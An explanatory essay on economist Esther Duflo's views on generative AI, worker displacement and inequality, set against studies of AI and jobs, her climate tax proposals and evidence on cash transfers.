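# Esther Duflo on generative AI, inequality and workers

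## Duflo's work and her public remarks on AI since 2022

Esther Duflo is a French-American development economist who studies poverty and what governments and charities can do about it. She shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in economics with Abhijit Banerjee, her husband and frequent co-author, and Michael Kremer, for their experimental approach to reducing global poverty. They mainly use randomised trials, which assign a programme by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences between groups to it.

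Duflo studied history and economics at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and received her doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1999. She taught at MIT until 2026, according to *About Esther Duflo*, a profile from the American Academy of Political and Social Science (AAPSS). She has also held a chair in poverty and public policy at the Collège de France since 2022. In 2003 she co-founded the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research centre. J-PAL's researchers run trials of anti-poverty programmes, and its staff work with governments to expand the ones that succeed. In 2026 she and Banerjee moved to Switzerland, where she is Lemann Foundation Professor in Economics at the University of Zurich, according to her August 2026 curriculum vitae (Duflo 2026).

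Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request, came into wide public use in late 2022, after Duflo had done most of the work that made her name. Her best-documented public appearances since then have dealt with poverty and climate change. In them she says a good deal about inequality and something about workers, but it would be a mistake to read these remarks as veiled comments on AI. She may have addressed AI elsewhere, since she speaks often and to the press of several countries.

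### How a randomised trial works

Duflo traces her interest in trials to a study of school textbooks, which she described on the podcast VoxTalks Economics (2023). Kremer and his colleagues wanted to know whether giving children more textbooks would help them learn. In a trial of this kind, researchers use a lottery to choose which schools get the books, and the other schools carry on as before. Later they test pupils in both groups, and the difference between the average scores is the estimated effect of the textbooks. Because the lottery decides which schools get the books, any initial differences in wealth or teaching between the groups are due to chance, and with enough schools they roughly cancel out.

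The textbooks did not help. The result surprised the researchers, the people handing out the books, and Duflo, who concluded from it that economists are often confident about things they do not know.

Other trials have had better results. In a 2026 interview with Nickl and Gull in *Tailored Development Aid*, published by the University of Zurich, Duflo cited an early J-PAL study by Kremer and Ted Miguel. It tested preventive treatment for intestinal worms among schoolchildren in parts of Kenya where infection was common. The treatment is a pill taken every six months, which costs almost nothing. Children who took it missed fewer days of school and, by Duflo's account, earned about 25 percent more as adults than children who did not. At Davos in 2007, she and Kremer proposed Deworm the World, a programme to spread the treatment, and India later adopted it as national policy.

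Some effects take many years to appear. In 2008 Duflo, Kremer and Pascaline Dupas awarded secondary-school scholarships in Ghana to randomly chosen boys and girls who had earned a place but could not pay for it. At first the scholarships made no difference to wages, partly because many recipients were still waiting for a job. The largest gains came later, among the recipients' children, whose mortality was half that of children in the comparison group. Duflo compared this sort of research to a long stew, which needs attention only now and then but cannot be hurried.

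A trial can establish whether an AI tutor raises marks in a given set of schools, because other schools can go without it. It is much harder to see how a trial could establish generative AI's effect on wages across a whole country, because the technology reaches nearly everyone at once and leaves no comparison group. An economist who trusts trials above other evidence therefore has a reason to be slow to take a public position on the larger question.

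### AI in her own research

Duflo spoke directly about AI before generative AI arrived. Marketplace's *A Nobel Prize winner in economics uses AI to make poverty research* (2019) presented her view that AI can help governments allocate scarce resources. She was referring to machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data. An ordinary trial yields an average effect, which may hide that a programme did a great deal in some villages and nothing in others. Machine learning can help researchers find "where the program is the most effective", she explained in a passage that MIT News quoted, and so where a government on a limited budget would want to expand it. This remark about a tool for research and administration has no bearing on whether machines will replace workers.

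J-PAL has since begun studying AI itself. Its initiative, Project AI Evidence, connects governments, technology companies and nonprofits with economists who evaluate AI products meant to fight poverty. One example in MIT News' *New J-PAL research and policy initiative to test and scale AI innovations* is Letrus, a platform that gives Brazilian high school students rapid feedback on their writing. J-PAL researchers found it effective in closing achievement gaps between public and private school students. AI has therefore narrowed an inequality in at least one case, although the inequality was between students, not workers, and the tool was built for the classroom.

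Several studies in J-PAL's Project AI Evidence (PAIE) concern workers more directly. In Kenya, David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and their co-authors are working with a company that labels data for machine learning to measure how an introductory AI course affects workers, with and without a job referral. In the United States, Peter Bergman and co-authors are testing coaching by a large language model for job applicants from underrepresented groups. Bergman is also studying whether using a chatbot during hiring changes demographic disparities in who gets the job. Duflo's own part in the project is a health study in India with Frank Schilbach and others.

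The list suggests that economists around Duflo consider the effect of AI on job seekers an open question that deserves funding and fieldwork. It does not show what she expects the answer to be, and being named on a health study does not indicate a researcher's opinion about the labour market.

### Public appearances from 2022 to 2025

No appearance by Duflo since 2022 has come to light at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, which bring prize-winners together with young researchers in southern Germany. Simon Johnson, another economist at MIT, lectured on technology and global inequality in the age of AI at the August 2025 meeting, according to MIT's *Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings* (2025).

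Duflo's record for these years begins in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, when she told the *New Statesman* that climate change is "a problem from hell politically". In *Esther Duflo*, the interviewer, Nuttall (2022), presented the remark alongside *Good Economics for Hard Times*, which Duflo and Banerjee published in 2019 with rising inequality and environmental catastrophe in mind.

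The appearance with the title closest to the subject of AI was Duflo's 25-minute interview with Eleni Giokos of CNN at the World Government Summit in Dubai on 14 February 2023. The session was called "Re-thinking Social Protection for the Digital Age". Social protection means benefits, pensions and other support against poverty, and "the digital age" could cover anything from mobile payments to chatbots. World Government Summit's *Esther Duflo* is a programme listing that includes none of her answers, so the title is poor evidence of her views.

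Much more survives of Duflo's 2023 interview in Paris, which was part of a policy forum at the Paris School of Economics. Tim Phillips, the host of VoxTalks Economics, asked her how development economics should respond to the challenges of the century. She began by saying that poverty, infant deaths and deaths of mothers in childbirth had all halved in poor countries before the pandemic. She did not credit trials with all of this progress, and gave more weight to a new pragmatism among governments, which had begun to choose specific problems and try things out. Malawi, for instance, focused on maternal mortality and made impressive progress. She also said that dozens of experiments had found no evidence that people worked less when they received cash transfers (money paid directly to people by a government or charity).

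The part of the interview most relevant to inequality was about the debt that rich countries owe poor ones for warming the planet, which Duflo put at about 500 billion dollars a year. She took the emissions for which rich countries are responsible, including those from making their imports in places such as China and India, and counted 37 dollars for each tonne. That is an estimate of the monetary value of the extra deaths a tonne of carbon causes, using a standard value of a statistical life. Her total implies roughly 13.5 billion tonnes a year. Most of the deaths will occur in poor countries, which are already hot and where people have less money to protect themselves.

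She called the total a first estimate and hoped to let people vary the assumptions and reach their own. She was also frank about her chances of persuading anyone. J-PAL had influenced governments in developing countries by helping them do better what they already wanted to do, whereas climate compensation requires the citizens of rich countries to agree to pay, after a pandemic in which, she said, those countries had sent poor ones neither money nor vaccines. Mangia (2021) had reported her making a related point in *La Repubblica*, that rich and poor share a common destiny. She wanted the payment understood as elementary justice, not charity.

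Duflo did not extend this argument to AI in that exchange. In such an extension, technology companies would take the place of the emitters, and displaced workers the place of the people who die of heat. Her case depends on a measurable harm and a causal chain from a tonne of carbon to a death, and nobody has a comparable figure for the damage a given AI system does to a given worker.

Banerjee, by contrast, has discussed AI and work at length, in an interview that *Nikkei Asia* published in February 2024. Takami (2024), in *AI 'work-free society' may not be happier, says Banerjee of MIT*, asked whether technological advances can make people happier when rich countries already struggle with income inequality and low growth. The headline summarizes Banerjee's answer, and he also thought that AI could "change education". Although the two economists have written books together and share a prize,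 Duflo took no part in the interview, and these views are Banerjee's.

Duflo also had a short column, *Le Biais d'Esther Duflo*, on the French public radio station France Culture. The podcast database Rephonic lists fourteen episodes and describes three, each under three minutes long. All three are about the United States, and none is about AI. They cover the rise in deaths among pregnant women since the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the mood before the presidential election of November 2024, and the end of affirmative action at leading universities. Two of them concern who gains and who loses from a change in the law.

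In 2025 Duflo spoke about poverty, economic science and public policy to the Economy of Francesco, a movement of young economists and entrepreneurs inspired by Pope Francis, ahead of its November gathering. In *Poverty and Public Policies*, Santori (2025) described the conversation's starting point as deliberately unoriginal, namely that poverty is a social problem that people must deal with. Santori wrote that institutions should aim to rethink structures and not only treat symptoms. This relates to a common complaint that trials improve programmes one at a time without changing the wider structure of an economy.

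### The Zurich interview and the rest of 2026

Duflo answered a similar complaint in the interview Nickl and Gull conducted with her and Banerjee before their move. Asked for the fundamental insight of her work, she said there might not be one. Poverty is many problems, in areas such as health, schooling, climate and governance, and she would take them one by one, much as doctors look for treatments for particular cancers rather than a single cure. She resisted calling the resulting questions "small" and preferred "well-defined". She said that programmes J-PAL's network had evaluated and then helped to expand had reached more than 800 million people.

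The interviewers asked which issues scientists and policymakers should address most urgently. Duflo named the effect of climate change on the poor, and then the lives of the poorest people more broadly, including children who still die from malaria, diarrhoea or lack of immunisation. AI does not come up in the conversation. The interviewers did not ask about it, and J-PAL was building a research programme on AI, so her silence is weak evidence that she was indifferent to it.

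Duflo does discuss workers, though they are farm and construction workers in India. She and Banerjee were preparing a book on climate and poverty with Michael Greenstone of the University of Chicago, for which they asked outdoor workers whether they could stop on very hot days. Almost all said no, because they are not paid for days they don't work. Duflo proposed a cash transfer on those days, which she thought would save many lives. These workers face dangerous heat but keep their jobs, so their situation differs from that of an office worker whose tasks a machine has taken over. In both cases, though, people without savings cannot easily change what they do, even when carrying on is bad for them.

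Near the end, the interviewers asked how economic research can make the world a better place. "We have built our careers largely by not making predictions," Duflo replied, speaking for Banerjee as well, adding that they should probably continue. She was not talking about AI, but the remark suggests that she would be reluctant to forecast job losses from it. However, her price for a tonne of carbon does rest on projections of future deaths, and she was willing to present it publicly because she judged the underlying research good enough. In the same answer, she said that the technology for dealing with climate change largely exists and that the obstacle is political, since climate policies create winners and losers.

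Her keynote at the Zurich economics department's research night that year was also about fairness in climate policy. University of Zurich's *Esther Duflo Keynote* (2026) describes it as a case for international cooperation and evidence-based policy. The Taobuk festival in Sicily gave her its 2026 award, and in Famiglia Cristiana's *La premio Nobel per l’Economia Esther Duflo*, an interview on defeating poverty, she said that the ultra-rich should pay more tax. The alumni association of the Paris School of Economics, where she is president, scheduled a public conversation with her for 20 November that year. The announcement, PSE Alumni's *A conversation with Esther Duflo*, gives no topic.

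## Whether AI will widen inequality among workers

Duflo's most direct known statement about AI and jobs dates from June 2021, about seventeen months before ChatGPT's release. She made it in the *La Repubblica* interview where she spoke of rich and poor sharing a common destiny. European governments were investing in clean energy and digital technology to recover from the pandemic, and Mangia raised the risk that this spending would increase inequality. Duflo replied that automation certainly carried that risk, as did digitalisation and AI.

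Duflo expected many existing jobs to become redundant because machines and software can take over simple, routine operations. The effect on workers depends on whether new jobs appear for people like those who held the old ones, and on how easily they can get them. She did not claim to know how this would turn out. But judging from history, she thought such transitions are very slow and people suffer enormously in the meantime, so she wanted social protection to help them through.

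The argument could hold even in an economy that creates a new job for every one it loses, provided that the new jobs go to different people.

The argument's first step now holds up less well than the rest, because generative AI can draft reports, write code and analyse documents, which is seldom routine work and often pays well. Monroe (2025), in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, reported that Americans with higher wages are more exposed to AI, depending on how people use it. Exposure means roughly that AI could do or assist with part of a job, so it is a poor predictor of job losses. If AI did displace well-paid analysts, the gap between analysts and cleaners might shrink, while a new one might open between the analysts who kept their jobs and those who lost them.

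### Why displaced workers stay where they are

A displaced worker is someone whose job disappears because of technology, trade or another economic change. In *Good Economics for Hard Times*, Banerjee and Duflo argue that real labour markets are sticky, meaning that workers are slow to change job, occupation or region when conditions change. They dispute simple economic models in which displaced workers soon move to the places and industries that are hiring.

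They gave Greece as one example when they discussed the book with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog. Unemployment there was 27 percent in 2013 and 2014, and Greeks were free to work anywhere in the European Union. Yet fewer than 350,000 of them, at most 3 percent of the population, appear to have moved elsewhere in Europe between 2010 and 2015.

A charity tested whether people stay because they don't know about jobs elsewhere in Rangpur, a part of Bangladesh where people go hungry for a season every year. It told some villagers, chosen at random, what they could earn in the cities, and this had no effect on how many left. It offered others $11.50, roughly the cost of the journey, and a couple of days' food if they went, which brought 22 percent more migrants to the city. Almost all of them found work, and their families consumed 50 percent more calories on average. The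 following year only about half of these additional migrants went back to the city, although they knew from experience that they could get a job.

Banerjee and Duflo attributed much of people's reluctance to move to what they would leave behind. Friends and relatives help in an emergency, and a newcomer has none nearby. Housing and childcare are also uncertain in a new place. Employers tend to keep responsible positions for people they know and trust, so a 40-year-old who has been promoted in one place must start again at the bottom in another. In the 1950s, 7 percent of Americans moved to a different county each year, and by the time of the interview fewer than 4 percent did. When competition from lower-cost Chinese producers cost Americans their jobs, most of them stayed, and many eventually left the labour force. Their towns then declined further, because people without wages stop going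 to restaurants and shops. Banerjee and Duflo noted that new technology can cause the same kind of decline.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can widen inequality even when the economy as a whole does well. Suppose a town loses 100 office jobs paying $40,000 a year, while a distant city gains 100 jobs paying $44,000. Thirty of the displaced workers move to the city and take jobs there. The other 70 stay and at first find no work, so employers in the city hire 70 young people starting their first job. The country has as many jobs as before, and total wages from them have risen by 10 percent, from $4 million to $4.4 million. But the displaced workers' combined earnings have fallen by two-thirds, from $4 million to $1.32 million. If ten more of them find work each year, the last ten will wait seven years, and together the 70 will have lost 280 years of work.

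The distributional effects of an economic change are who gains and who loses from it, and by how much. Banerjee and Duflo said that economists tend to underestimate the distributional effects of trade because they assume that people will change jobs.

It is less clear how well the mechanism fits generative AI. Most of the evidence for it concerns moves between places, and an accounts clerk who loses a job to software may live in a city with many vacancies. The loss of seniority carries over most easily. A clerk who retrains as a care worker may not need to move, but still starts at the bottom, with employers who have no reason yet to trust a newcomer with much responsibility.

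### Smaller gaps in performance

AI also changes how well people do the work they have, and most of the evidence on this points towards more equality. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran a randomised trial with 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss, worked through several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. They had a reason to try, because good answers earned up to about $18 in supermarket gift cards, when Argentina's hourly minimum wage was a little over a dollar.

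The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course after secondary school with people who had completed less than half or none. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average member of that group would have scored higher than about 71 percent of the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which narrowed the gap to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size.

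These figures also imply that less educated people with AI did better, on average, than more educated people without it. Much therefore depends on who has access. María Lombardi (2026), one of the researchers, made this point in *AI can equalize not eliminate fundamental abilities*, an article for a wider audience, and urged firms and governments to ensure that the workers with the most to gain can get the tools.

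Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the root cause of the problem and recall some details. Less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.171 standard deviations, but they trailed the more educated AI users by 0.200, so most of the equalizing effect seems to have disappeared without the assistant. On the main task, heavy users of the assistant tended to do well even if they put in little effort. In the follow-up, they did substantially better only if they had also worked hard at the task.

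Most studies inside firms have found the same pattern. In the best-known one, Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as they received an AI assistant. Problems solved per hour rose by 15 percent overall and by around 30 percent among novices and less skilled agents. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, noted that agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't.

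Cruces and colleagues reviewed some exceptions. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs AI-based business advice and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit, because those who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Daniotti and colleagues studied more than 160,000 software developers and found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones. An assistant may help weak performers most when the task is well-defined and the answer is easy to use. Running a small business is not a well-defined task, and advice on it is hard to use because an owner with poor judgement can follow bad advice as readily as good.

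### Larger gaps in employment

A trial of this kind fixes the task and the number of people doing it, but employers can change both. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked employment in American payroll records from the company ADP from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026. They found no economy-wide job loss associated with AI, but among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (89/110 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15 percent shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

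Young people's employment appears to have fallen mainly because employers hired fewer of them, with little increase in departures. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. In occupations where people use it more to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers. Base pay changed little. The researchers suggest that AI is good at applying knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is much of what a recent graduate offers, and less good at what people learn through years of practice.

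This supports Duflo's argument but also complicates it. She asked whether new jobs would be available to people like those who did the old ones, and for young people in exposed occupations the answer so far is discouraging. But most of them were not displaced, because they never had the jobs. They are also not the people a sticky labour market should hurt most, because a 23-year-old usually has no mortgage, no children at school and no seniority to lose. The 40-year-old in Banerjee and Duflo's account does have seniority to lose, but on this evidence AI has so far had little effect on the employment of experienced workers.

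How much of the gap AI caused is also uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as patterns, not causal estimates. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gaps are larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, also cites similar findings on young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

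Leigh collected evidence on the other side. One group of researchers attributes most of the American slowdown in youth hiring to working from home, which makes new recruits harder to train and supervise. In Australia, a government department found that outcomes for entry-level workers had mostly held up. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that firms adopting chatbots were not driving the fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations. The Danish result is the hardest to reconcile with an AI explanation, because one would expect the firms that use AI to be the ones that stop hiring. It doesn't quite settle the matter, since firms without AI might be cutting back because they are losing customers to firms with it.

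AI can narrow gaps in performance among workers while widening gaps in employment. If 100 agents at a support centre answer a fixed number of calls, and an AI assistant makes them 15 percent more productive on average, 87 can do the work. Because agents leave all the time, the manager can leave 13 posts empty without dismissing anyone. Novices at the centre now perform more like veterans and may in time earn more like them. But the 13 people who would have been hired as novices next year are looking for work elsewhere, and a study of the centre's agents would miss them.

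Wages are only part of income. When AI takes over a worker's task, some of the payment for it goes to the technology's owners. Leigh points to a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, so households that already have wealth benefit most. Total inequality could then rise even if pay became more equal. Leigh also sees a danger to countries such as India and the Philippines, which export services that AI may soon provide more cheaply.

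### Aghion's case for growth and jobs

The support centre loses 13 posts only if the number of calls stays the same. If better service brings in 15 percent more business, it needs all 100 agents. Philippe Aghion, a 2025 Nobel laureate in economics who, like Duflo, teaches at the Collège de France, thinks something like this happens in practice. *Ignore the doomsayers*, an article he wrote with Bunel and Xavier Jaravel, draws on data from French firms between 2018 and 2020. Firms that adopted AI tended to increase both sales and total employment. The relationship was positive even for occupations often considered vulnerable, such as accounting, telemarketing and secretarial work, although some uses of AI, including administrative ones, had small negative effects.

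They also expect AI to speed up growth. Based on earlier technological revolutions, they estimate that it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. A second method, which adds up the savings on individual tasks, gives a median of 0.68 points. Daron Acemoglu, who devised that method, got only 0.07. The two results differ because they rest on different readings of similar evidence about which tasks AI can do and how much it saves, so no single figure deserves much weight.

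The French employment data predate generative AI and show only an association. Firms that were already growing may have been the ones that could afford to adopt AI, and Aghion and Bunel found that adopters were much larger and more productive than other firms. Even if AI did cause the growth, some of it may have come from taking business from competitors. Aghion and Bunel accept this, and say that the main risk to workers is displacement by workers at other firms that use AI. Duflo's concern about displacement applies as much to a bookkeeper who loses a job this way as to one whose own employer bought the software.

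The two laureates are closer on timing than their reputations might suggest. Aghion said in Barcelona in June 2026 that AI could destroy jobs before it began to create them, according to El Deber's *Nobel de Economía defiende que la IA destruirá empleos pero acabará creando* (2026). He was confident that growth and new occupations would follow if governments adopted suitable education and labour policies. Duflo's argument is about the people who live through the period before those gains arrive, and a good average outcome ten years later does not address it.

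Aghion's case, however, weakens Duflo's comparison with Chinese competition, which moved production out of American towns. If firms that adopt AI expand where they are, many workers could change tasks without changing employer, and the obstacles that Banerjee and Duflo described would matter less. Neither side yet has a good estimate of how many people could do this. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* discusses relevant work by Manning and Aguirre on which groups and places are more likely to adapt if they lose jobs to AI.

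The speed of the technology may matter as much as the number of jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, calling for urgent preparation. Anton Korinek, one of its organisers, said that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. The announcement does not quote Duflo, but if Korinek is right, her worry becomes more serious, because nothing suggests that a 40-year-old can rebuild a career any faster than before.

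### Project AI Evidence and trials that date

J-PAL's Project AI Evidence, launched in February 2026, addresses narrower questions about particular tools. In Kenya and India, researchers will evaluate tools that fit lessons to what each child already knows, and in Italy they are testing whether AI can reduce gender bias among teachers (Philipp, 2026, *Project AI Evidence*).

In the study closest to Duflo's concern with workers, Jasmin Baier and Christian Meyer will measure whether Compass, a chatbot in Kenya, changes how people search for work and whether they find it. Compass helps job seekers identify their skills, including those learned in informal work, and matches them with openings. More than a million young Kenyans enter the labour market each year. The Rangpur experiment gives some reason for caution, because information about city wages did not increase migration there. But Compass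 offers more than information, and it might help if the main obstacle is that employers can't see what applicants can do.

Any result will apply to the version of Compass that people used. Wani (2026), in *AI RCTs Are Booming*, sees a particular difficulty in running randomised trials of a technology that changes rapidly while more people adopt it. Participants in the Argentine trial, for example, used GPT-4.1 in late 2025, and people had better models at work by the time the results were in circulation. A stronger model might close the remaining gap between education groups, or it might do the whole task and leave neither group much to add. Wide adoption causes a different problem. If people in the comparison group use chatbots of their own, the trial will understate AI's effects.

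Duflo's slow method of research suits a deworming pill, which changes little in twenty years. Chatbots change faster, so the most lasting findings will probably be about the people who use them, such as whether a job seeker who learns of a better job in another town will go there.

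## Who should receive the gains, and how workers should be helped

Duflo believes that if AI makes a country richer, society chooses who receives the extra income. Clement (2021) asked her in *Affiliate Spotlight*, a November 2020 interview for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, whether a country must give up some growth to spread opportunity more widely. She thought this trade-off was probably a fallacy. She said that neither theory nor evidence shows a clear link between inequality and growth in either direction, and that how people share growth is "a question of what societies decide".

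Her main example was the United States since the Reagan administration, where unions weakened, top tax rates fell and the minimum wage eroded. Inequality rose, but she saw no sign that growth did, and countries that cut their tax rates more have not grown faster than others. She acknowledged that the United States is a single case and that the sample is small. These comparisons also concern past tax cuts, so they are indirect evidence of how a new tax would affect investment in AI, a question she and Clement did not discuss.

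The same economic growth can raise or lower the poorer half's share of income, depending on how much of the gain it receives. Suppose the poorer half of a country earns 20 dollars of a total of 100, and the total grows by 10. If the poorer half gets 2 of the 10 dollars, its share stays at 20 percent. If it gets 5, its share rises to almost 23 percent, and if it gets nothing, its share falls to about 18 percent.

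In the 2021 interview in which she named AI as a risk to equality, Duflo told Mangia that Milton Friedman's doctrine, under which a company's only real responsibility is to make a profit, needed replacing. She said companies should instead respect government, by being willing to pay taxes and to see tax rates revised, and respect workers, by protecting their dignity in hiring, pay and dismissal. She also wanted companies to respect the Earth in how they make and sell their products.

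A duty to dismiss people decently would help a bookkeeper whose employer replaces her with accounting software, but not young people whom employers never hired. The duty to pay taxes matters more for them, because taxes can fund help for people without an employer.

### Her taxes on billionaires and multinationals

Duflo's most detailed tax proposal is meant to compensate poor countries for climate damage. She is not known to have applied it to AI profits, but it shows which taxes she considers fair and achievable, and how much she thinks they would raise.

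In her lecture slides *Good Economics for warmer times*, she puts the climate debt she described in Paris at $518 billion a year. She proposes that rich countries pay it with money raised from large companies and very rich people.

The first of her two taxes builds on an agreement that 137 countries and jurisdictions reached in October 2021, under which large multinationals pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits. If a German company pays only 10 percent on its profits in Singapore, Germany collects the other 5. Duflo would raise the minimum and give the extra revenue to a fund for poor countries. In her slides, she uses estimates from the EU Tax Observatory, a research group, that the tax would raise 205 billion euros with a 15 percent minimum, 318 billion with 18 percent and 431 billion with 20 percent. Going from 15 to 20 percent would therefore raise another 226 billion euros.

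The second is an annual tax of 2 percent on the wealth of the world's 3,000 richest people, which would raise another 214 billion, or about 71 million each on average, according to the slides. Fortune's *Nobel laureate Esther Duflo proposes taxing 3000 billionaires* (2024) explained that the 2 percent includes income tax already paid. Someone with $10 billion who pays $50 million in income tax would thus owe another $150 million, for a total of $200 million. Mongabay India's *A radical new proposal to raise funds for climate damages* (2025) described the rate as 2 percent of income. That would be a far smaller tax, $10 million if the same fortune earned 5 percent a year.

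When Samuelson asked about the sums in *Behind the billionaire climate tax* in 2024, Duflo rounded them to $200 billion from companies and $250 billion from the very rich. She called the $450 billion total, which is $68 billion short of the debt, "the easy money that I can see". In a *Financial Times* interview that spring, she reached $500 billion with a corporate tax rate of only 18 percent, which she said would raise about $200 billion. Judging by her slides, that increase would raise about 113 billion euros, so the 20 percent version is more consistent.

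Duflo, Banerjee and Greenstone have since put a larger version of their plan to the COP30 President's Council on Economics, Finance, and Climate, a group of economists advising the host of the 2025 UN climate conference. Mongabay India reported that the new version values the damage at about $130 a tonne instead of $37, which brings the debt to at least $1.8 trillion for emissions in 2022. Almost all of the increase comes from the higher price, since the implied emissions, nearly 14 billion tonnes, are much the same as before. Their proposed payments would have cost $737 billion in 2024. They expect the two taxes to raise $500 billion to $550 billion a year at first, about 70 percent of that cost, and suggest that taxes on aviation or financial transactions could raise more.

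In *Externalities should be handled with care*, a post on Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner objected that a tax on the rich does little about global warming. The textbook remedy for pollution is a tax on the pollution, set at the cost it imposes on others. The 2025 plan partly answers this objection, because poor countries would have to introduce a carbon price to receive the money. Sumner also argued that rich countries have done poor ones far more good than harm through technology that lengthened lives and raised incomes, and that adding up moral debts in this way leads to absurd results.

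Duflo concedes in her slides that the taxes have no explicit connection to emissions. That is a weakness in a climate tax, but it would make the same taxes easier to use for AI. The corporate minimum tax applies to the profits of any sufficiently large multinational, whether it sells oil or software, and the wealth tax would apply to a fortune made from AI without anyone working out how much of it came from replacing workers. The two taxes would also complement each other. An AI company that spends more than it earns has no profit to tax, but its founders may already be billionaires because investors expect profits later.

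Duflo would send all the revenue from these taxes to poor countries, so an American clerk who loses a job to AI would get nothing. A call-centre worker in India who loses a job to AI might get a payment, but because of the weather, not the lost job. If a government used these taxes to help its own displaced workers, it would be serving a different purpose from Duflo's, and most of the recipients would be much richer than the people she wants to help.

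Duflo notes in her slides that the corporate tax needs approval from national legislatures, some of which are unlikely to give it. She suggests that Europe could act alone by taxing the local sales of foreign companies that pay too little tax. She also cites a survey in which more than 67 percent of people in every country studied supported a global wealth tax on millionaires.

### Taxing automation itself

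Other economists have proposed taxing automation directly. Nathan Zorzi of Dartmouth College and a co-author studied what happens when firms automate without considering the harm to their workers. In Dartmouth's *Study: Slowing Down Automation May Have Economic Benefits* (2022), Zorzi said that governments should tax automation to slow its adoption while displaced workers retrain and move to new jobs. The proceeds could pay for retraining or compensate the workers, although this suggestion went beyond the study.

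This fits Duflo's diagnosis closely, because she thinks the suffering happens during the years of transition. The taxes she proposes would not change the speed of automation and would at best pay for some of the harm afterwards. An automation tax would give people more time, but it would also delay the gains.

Iván Werning of MIT was more cautious in the research behind the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *When robots proliferate, should protectionism prevail*. He found that very modest taxes on using such technologies may be justified in some cases, but that taxing their developers is undesirable because it would impede innovation. Even a modest tax on use would be difficult to design for generative AI. A tax inspector can count robot arms on a factory floor, but a company's invoice for a chatbot subscription doesn't show whether the chatbot replaced an employee or helped one do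 more.

### Whether cash makes people work less

Duflo has more evidence for paying people directly than for any other form of help. The cash experiments she cited on VoxTalks Economics in 2023 did not find that recipients worked less. In some of them, recipients worked more because they were less stressed and could concentrate better. The usual objection to such payments is that people work because they need money, so they need to work less if they have more of it. Duflo called this a powerful theory, one that students learn in the first semester of an economics degree.

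She had made a similar point to Mangia with a less scientific example, that American sports leagues cap team spending on salaries and the players have not become lazy. She thought people greatly overrate financial incentives, for the rich as well as the poor.

Much of the evidence comes from poor and middle-income countries. Banerjee, Rema Hanna, Gabriel Kreindler and Benjamin Olken (2017), in *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient*, reanalysed seven randomised trials of government cash programmes in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that the money discouraged work. In Kenya, Banerjee and other colleagues are studying a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of need or whether they work. Adults in some villages receive about $22.50 a month for twelve years, while those in other villages were promised two years of payments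 or got a single lump sum. After about two years, recipients were not working less overall, but they had shifted from wage work towards running their own small businesses.

The clearest contrary evidence comes from *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024), published a year after Duflo's podcast. The study followed 3,000 adults on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. A lottery gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and the other 2,000 got $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group, and a few percent fewer of them had or sought a job. Their income from other sources was roughly $1,500 to $2,000 a year lower.

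That effect is real but limited. The larger payment was worth $11,400 a year more than the smaller one, so recipients gave up at most about a sixth of the difference and were still more than $9,000 better off. They spent the extra time mostly on leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs, although the money might have let them wait for a better offer.

Duflo's claim therefore holds better in the places where she works than in the United States. A plausible reason is that many people in a Kenyan village would start a business if they had the money, so a cash transfer can create work for them by paying for a shop's stock. Most people in Texas work for an employer, and $1,000 a month doesn't create a job for them. Displaced workers in rich countries are in the same position as the Texans. However, none of these trials selected people because a machine had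 taken over their work, and someone who has just lost a career may search harder for a job than the average participant, or may give up sooner.

Cost also limits what a rich country can do. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. Duflo's two taxes, levied worldwide, would raise about a sixth of that. A government would have to pay everyone much less or pay only some people.

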